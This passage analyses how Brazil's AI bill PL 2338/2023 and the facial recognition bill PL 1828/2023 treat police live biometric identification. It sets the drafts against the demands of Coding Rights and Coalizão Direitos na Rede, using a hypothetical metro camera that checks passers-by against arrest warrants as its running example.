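The exceptions in article 14 covered criminal investigations with a judge's permission, searches for victims and missing people, crimes in progress, and the capture of fugitives or people with arrest warrants. Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its co-signatories replied that none of these exceptions would stop the cameras from scanning everyone. Even if the police may look only for one missing child in a station, the software has to examine every face that passes.

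This is a good argument against the exception for arrest warrants, which would have allowed most of what Smart Sampa does and could have justified permanent cameras across a city. It works less well against a narrow search. If a judge let the police search for one child in one station for one day, the cameras would still scan thousands of innocent people, but far fewer than a permanent network would. The signatories did not discuss such limits. They held that general surveillance is disproportionate by nature, and cited Sergipe, where the authorities abandoned their system after a wrongful arrest.

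It is unclear whether the signatories meant their ban to cover later searches of recorded footage. Gomes's article applied only to identification "in real time", and the amendment may have kept that phrase. In justifying the amendment, the signatories condemned identification in public spaces "whether in real time or not", in line with the LAPIN note. If the amendment kept the phrase, they asked for a narrower ban than their reasoning supported.

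The proposed high-risk list had a related weakness. The original bill named 14 high-risk uses, and the signatories wanted ten of them restored, including education, recruitment, credit and health. They left out biometrics and predictive policing because they regarded these as excessive risks that should be prohibited. That was consistent, but it relied on the Senate agreeing to the prohibitions. If the senators had accepted the new list but kept the exceptions to article 14, the law would have allowed some police facial recognition without naming it as high risk. Regulators could still have classified it as high risk under the general criteria, which included large scale and discriminatory potential, but the protection would have depended on their decision.

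### Backing the bill without the ban

By July 2024 the coalition had also published an open letter urging Congress to pass the bill. In the letter, reported in Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*, it accused technology companies of lobbying against a vote with last-minute amendments, foreign trips and private events for senators. It described the bill as a good guide for regulation that could be improved, for example by banning facial recognition in public security and criminal justice.

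This was a sensible position for a coalition that wanted many other things from the bill, such as rights for people affected by automated decisions and duties to assess risks. If the bill had failed, Brazil would still have had no ban, and the light-touch approach of PL 21/2020 might have returned. But the coalition gave up some bargaining power, because senators could expect its support even if they kept the exceptions for the police. That was a considerable concession for an organisation whose main aim was to remove the cameras.

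Between 2022 and 2024, Coding Rights and its allies put these main demands on facial recognition and related policing tools to the Senate:

1. Prohibit facial recognition in public security at every level of government, including through private contractors. (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, Coding Rights and other signatories, 8 March 2022; sent to the Senate on 20 June)
2. Stop existing projects, help those harmed to seek redress, and publish impact reports. (The same signatories and dates)
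3. Before adopting any AI system, ask whether it is necessary and whom it would harm. (Coding Rights alone, 30 June 2022)
4. Treat the proposed local bans on facial recognition in public spaces as a model for regulation. (Coding Rights alone, 30 June 2022)
5. Ban facial recognition in public spaces and predictive policing, and let the regulator add further prohibitions. (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 30 June 2022)
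6. Prohibit biometric identification for public security, both live and retrospective. (Azevedo and colleagues for the coalition, August 2023)
7. Move criminal risk assessment and the analysis of crime data from high risk to the prohibited uses. (Azevedo and colleagues for the coalition, August 2023)
8. Delete all four exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification. (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira and four other groups, 9 May 2024)
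9. Extend the prohibitions in article 13 to development and distribution. (The same six signatories, 9 May 2024)
10. Restore ten named uses to the high-risk list, leaving out biometrics and predictive policing as uses to prohibit. (The same six signatories, 9 May 2024)
11. Pass the bill, and add a ban on facial recognition in public security and criminal justice. (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, July 2024)

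## How the bill's biometric rules compare with the demands

No version of PL 2338/2023 contains the total ban that Coding Rights and its allies demanded in 2022. Every version restricts how the police may identify people at a distance in public places, but the restriction became much weaker in 2024. For example, suppose the police connect a camera at a metro entrance to software that checks every passer-by against a list of people with arrest warrants.

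### The metro camera under each text

Article 15 of the original bill, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), would have barred police from using continuous remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless a specific federal law provided for it and a judge had authorized it in connection with a criminal case against a particular person. Police would also have needed one of three purposes: pursuing a crime with a maximum sentence of more than two years, finding victims or missing people, or responding to a crime in progress.

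Brazil had no such federal law, so the camera would have failed the first condition. Even if Congress had passed one, the police couldn't have loaded the whole list of warrants, because carrying out warrants was not one of the three purposes. A judge might have let them look for one man wanted for robbery, but the camera would still have scanned everyone at the entrance.

Article 15 was in effect a moratorium, a measure the 2022 open letter had rejected as too little. The article would still have halted live police systems until Congress acted.

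Eduardo Gomes's preliminary draft of April 2024 reversed the result for the metro camera. Article 14 prohibited real-time remote biometric identification with four exceptions, which Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and its co-signatories asked Gomes to delete. One exception, for fugitives and people with arrest warrants, fit the metro camera almost exactly.

In the middle of the year, Gomes (2024), in *Parecer*, his report to the Senate AI committee, moved the rule to article 13, item VII, and kept four exceptions:

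| Exception | Specific conditions |
|---|---|
| Criminal investigation or trial | A judge gives permission in advance, there are reasonable signs that the person took part, no other evidence is available, and the offence is not minor. |
| Victims, missing people, and serious and imminent threats to life or safety | None |
| Crime in progress | The maximum sentence is more than two years, and the police inform a judge immediately. |
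| Fugitives, arrest warrants and restrictions ordered by a court | None |

In all four cases, use had to be proportionate and strictly necessary, and a public official had to review the software's match. The third exception also met the coalition's practical objection to advance permission, made in its 2023 technical note.

Under this wording, the police could run the metro camera without asking a judge. A judge has issued each warrant on the list, but only to authorise an arrest, not the scanning of a whole station. The fourth exception also applies however minor the offence. Police could scan for someone wanted over unpaid child support without a judge's permission, which they would generally need to scan for a murder suspect who had no warrant against them.

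The strict necessity requirement leaves some room for a legal challenge. A court might decide that a permanent camera is unnecessary if officers could find most people on the list at home or at work. The police would reply that Congress had expressly approved this use.

The full Senate made only one change to the committee's text, a drafting change to article 44, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the official record of the bill. The committee approved its final version on 5 December 2024, and the Senate adopted it five days later, rejecting every floor amendment that its sponsor had not withdrawn. The committee had made larger changes since the middle of the year, accepting 27 amendments in full and more than 50 in part.

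The camera rule seems to have kept its main exceptions through those revisions. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported on the day of the vote that the bill prohibited live facial recognition in public spaces except in specific situations. In a statement published by Transparência Brasil in December 2025, the coalition and Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira place the rule in article 13, item VII, and describe its exceptions as wide enough to cover every current police use. Searching for people with arrest warrants is one of the main current uses, so by their account the passed bill would also allow the metro camera. The conditions in the table may not all have survived word for word.

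### The demands and the drafts

The next table rates the 2023 bill and the mid-2024 draft against the main demands. Based on the coalition's account of the passed bill, the draft's ratings for the total ban and the police exceptions also apply to it. Later amendments may have changed some of the other ratings.

| Demand | 2023 bill | Mid-2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ban police facial recognition completely (Coding Rights, the coalition and others) | Partly met: live use has to wait for a specific law | Not met: police may look for anyone with an arrest warrant |
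| Treat the proposed local bans as a model (Coding Rights alone) | Not met | Not met |
| Ask whether an AI system is necessary and whom it would harm before adopting it (Coding Rights alone) | Partly met: suppliers assess each system's risk first | Partly met: live identification must also be strictly necessary |
| Prohibit police searches of recorded footage (LAPIN researchers for the coalition) | Not met: these are high risk, so legal | Not met: the rule covers only real-time use |
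| Let the regulator add prohibited uses (the coalition) | Met | Not met: it may add only high-risk uses |
| Ban predictive policing (the coalition) | Not met: this is high risk | Partly met: police may not score people's risk of offending but may search data for crime patterns |
| Delete the four police exceptions (the coalition, the campaign and four other groups) | Does not apply | Not met |
| Extend the prohibitions to development and distribution (the same six) | Not met | Not met |
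| Name ten high-risk uses in the law (the same six) | Met | Partly met: most return, but credit scoring does not |
| Prohibit all autonomous weapons (the same six) | Not met | Met |

The campaigners did better on other technologies than on cameras. Their clearest gain was the ban on autonomous weapons. The April draft had prohibited only some of them, and Gomes widened the ban after the coalition asked for it. The request may have influenced him, but the timing doesn't prove it.

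Gomes thanked the coalition and the consumer institute IDEC, one of Coding Rights' partners, for their contributions. He also thanked banks, technology companies' associations and ABESE, which represents the electronic security industry. He did not name Coding Rights, but he presented the list as incomplete.

Before the Senate vote, coalition member André Fernandes, who directs a law and technology institute in Recife, told Brasil de Fato that the bill's text had improved but still left gaps in critical areas. He singled out facial recognition in public security as especially dangerous.

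### Do the exceptions escape regulation?

In the December 2025 statement, the coalition and the campaign argue that the exceptions cover every way Brazilian police now use facial recognition, and that none of the bill's governance rules apply to them. They call the result a regulatory vacuum.

They are nearly right about current uses. Smart Sampa's operators report finding missing people and people with arrest warrants, and the mid-2024 draft expressly allowed both uses. The draft would probably have ruled out a live version of the search that São Paulo's security secretary demonstrated on himself, if the target was neither wanted by a court nor in danger. But such searches are a small part of what the police say they do.

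The exceptions would also give the cameras a legal basis they now lack. Transparência Brasil and its co-signatories argue that police use is illegitimate partly because Congress has never passed the separate law that the LGPD requires for public security. If Congress listed the search for people with outstanding warrants as a lawful exception, opponents would find that argument harder to make in court. In this respect, the Senate's bill could leave them worse off than no law would, though its other rules might help them.

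The bill's strictest governance duties apply to high-risk systems. Under the mid-2024 draft, for example, developers and users of these systems would have to appoint someone responsible for governance, keep automatic logs, test reliability and use representative data. Public bodies would also have to record who used the system, in which case and for what purpose. The 2023 bill had listed biometric identification as high risk, but Gomes removed nearly all of it from that list, leaving only systems that recognise emotions.

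Gomes gave a weak reason for removing biometric identification from the high-risk list. Senator Carlos Viana had proposed an amendment that would have kept it there only when public authorities used it for criminal investigation and public security. Gomes accepted part of the amendment, explaining that the widespread use of biometric identification had shown that it generally can't cause significant harm. That may be true of unlocking a phone or logging in to a bank, but Gomes also removed police use, which Viana's amendment would have kept on the list.

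The mid-2024 draft still set some rules for police cameras. It exempted national defence but not policing, and it required a preliminary risk assessment, information security and measures against discriminatory bias for AI systems in general. Article 22 also required public bodies to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of a system's risks to people's rights, before they used biometric systems. If they could not remove or substantially reduce the risks, they had to stop using the system.

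It is more convincing to read article 22's clause on biometric systems as extending beyond high-risk systems, because otherwise it would cover almost nothing. A police force might object that the rest of the article deals with high-risk systems and that its cameras are not on the high-risk list. The regulator could also have classified police cameras as high risk.

If these provisions survived into the passed bill, "vacuum" is too strong, but the protection would still be weak. The camera rule itself sets no limit on how long or where the police may search, and it doesn't require them to publish error rates or delete the faces of people who do not match. Recorded footage has even less protection because article 13 covers only real-time identification, so police could search footage from the metro entrance without needing any of the four exceptions.

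### Objections from business

Businesses had a different complaint about the same rule. In *Categorização e avaliação de riscos em sistemas de IA*, a presentation to a Senate hearing, the lawyer Patricia Peck objected that the draft left unclear whether private organisations could use live identification in places open to the public. The draft prohibited the practice in general, with exceptions only for public security and the courts. Peck asked what this would mean for places such as shopping centres, banks, schools and football stadiums.

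The draft is ambiguous here. Read literally, it would have stopped a shop from using live facial recognition to spot a known thief at its door, but allowed the police outside to search the same crowd for people with warrants. A campaigner against surveillance might welcome the restriction on shops, but it would be odd for Congress to impose it by accident.

Peck suggested either making the bill less detailed or expressly mentioning AI video surveillance used for security, to meet legal and contractual obligations, and to protect vulnerable people. The second option would resolve the uncertainty mostly in favour of businesses, since almost any camera owner can say the camera is there for security. Congress could instead state whether the prohibition covers private users and list any exceptions one by one.

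She also warned that the high-risk rules on monitoring students and recognising emotions could significantly raise costs for nurseries, schools and homes for older people, though her slides include no estimate. She was also concerned that the regulator could reclassify a system after a company had already invested in it. That is a real risk for developers, but without this power the regulator couldn't respond when a system turned out to be more harmful than its developer had expected.

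### The dispute in the Chamber

The bill reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025. In late November, its rapporteur there, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, called the Senate text "too restrictive" and said limiting facial recognition would affect essential sectors such as public security. This account comes from Transparência Brasil and the other organisations that opposed him, so it may leave out qualifications.

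Ribeiro and the coalition drew almost opposite conclusions from the same article. The coalition has the better case under the mid-2024 wording, since police could keep using the cameras for their main purposes. They would need a judge's approval to search live for most suspects who had no warrant against them, and they couldn't use the technology to investigate minor offences. Ribeiro may have had these limits in mind, or the risk that courts would interpret "strictly necessary" narrowly, but neither would prevent police from looking for fugitives.

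The effect of loosening the rule would depend on how Ribeiro did it. If he only added exceptions, the police would gain more freedom with few extra duties. If he moved live identification from excessive risk to high risk, they could run more searches but would have to meet the stricter requirements on testing, logs and data. That change could still leave the metro camera under more supervision than it would have under the Senate's approach. Congress could also keep the prohibition and add that any system operating under an exception counts as high risk. This would answer the coalition's complaint about governance, but not its objection to scanning everyone.

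In August 2025 the coalition was still calling for a ban. In the December statement, the coalition and Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira asked Ribeiro to "create mechanisms to regulate" facial recognition in public spaces and to include controls and limits in the bill. They wanted a regulatory impact assessment, independent studies and public consultation before any public policy based on the technology.

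This was a large change in demands for a campaign founded to win a total ban. The 2022 open letter had argued that no safeguard could make police facial recognition acceptable, whereas asking for controls implies that some uses will continue. But the signatories still called the technology unconstitutional, arguing that it treats everyone as a suspect and violates the presumption of innocence, equality and data protection. If they are right, an impact assessment can't make it lawful.

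The coalition's shift to asking for controls was most likely tactical. In 2024 it was trying to remove exceptions from a bill it hoped to improve, while by late 2025 it was trying to stop Ribeiro from adding more exceptions. Asking for controls gave deputies who would never vote for a ban something they could support. But Ribeiro could add a few procedures, keep the cameras and say that he had met the request. The statement does not name Coding Rights, so it is poor evidence that the organization changed its position.

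Ribeiro had still not turned his criticism into a finished text when the Chamber's president put off the vote in June 2026.

### A separate law for the cameras

Deputies have moved faster on PL 1828/2023, which deals only with facial recognition and other biometric identification. Rodrigo Gambale introduced the bill, and Isnaldo Bulhões Jr. rewrote it as rapporteur. It reached the Senate on 31 August 2026, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2026), so the Chamber must have approved it by then. On 1 September it was awaiting referral within the Senate.

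Bulhões's version, as Câmara dos Deputados described it in July, would allow the cameras in stations, streets and public buildings but ban mass surveillance. Users would have to ensure transparency and respect for fundamental rights, and public bodies and transport companies could make agreements to modernise and connect their systems.

Under this version, the metro camera would be in a place the bill expressly approves, but the bill also prohibits mass surveillance. Coding Rights uses that term for any system that scans everyone who passes, and by that definition the bill would forbid the cameras it permits. A court would probably look for a narrower meaning, such as following people's movements without a specific reason. The police could then keep checking every face against the warrant list, and the prohibition would stop only more extensive tracking.

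Bulhões's rule for missing people is more precise. A relative or a competent authority would have to formally request the search, which would have a fixed time limit and be open to audit. Other passengers would still be scanned, but these conditions would make it harder to use one missing child to justify a permanent system. The Senate could reasonably apply similar limits to searches for people with outstanding warrants, which are probably far more common.

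PL 1828/2023 would also make the campaign's other routes to a ban harder. A federal law permitting cameras in stations and streets would strengthen the argument that states and cities have no power to ban them. Even if the campaign got all the exceptions deleted from the AI bill, PL 2338/2023, and Congress passed both bills, the police could argue that PL 1828/2023 should prevail because it deals more specifically with facial recognition.
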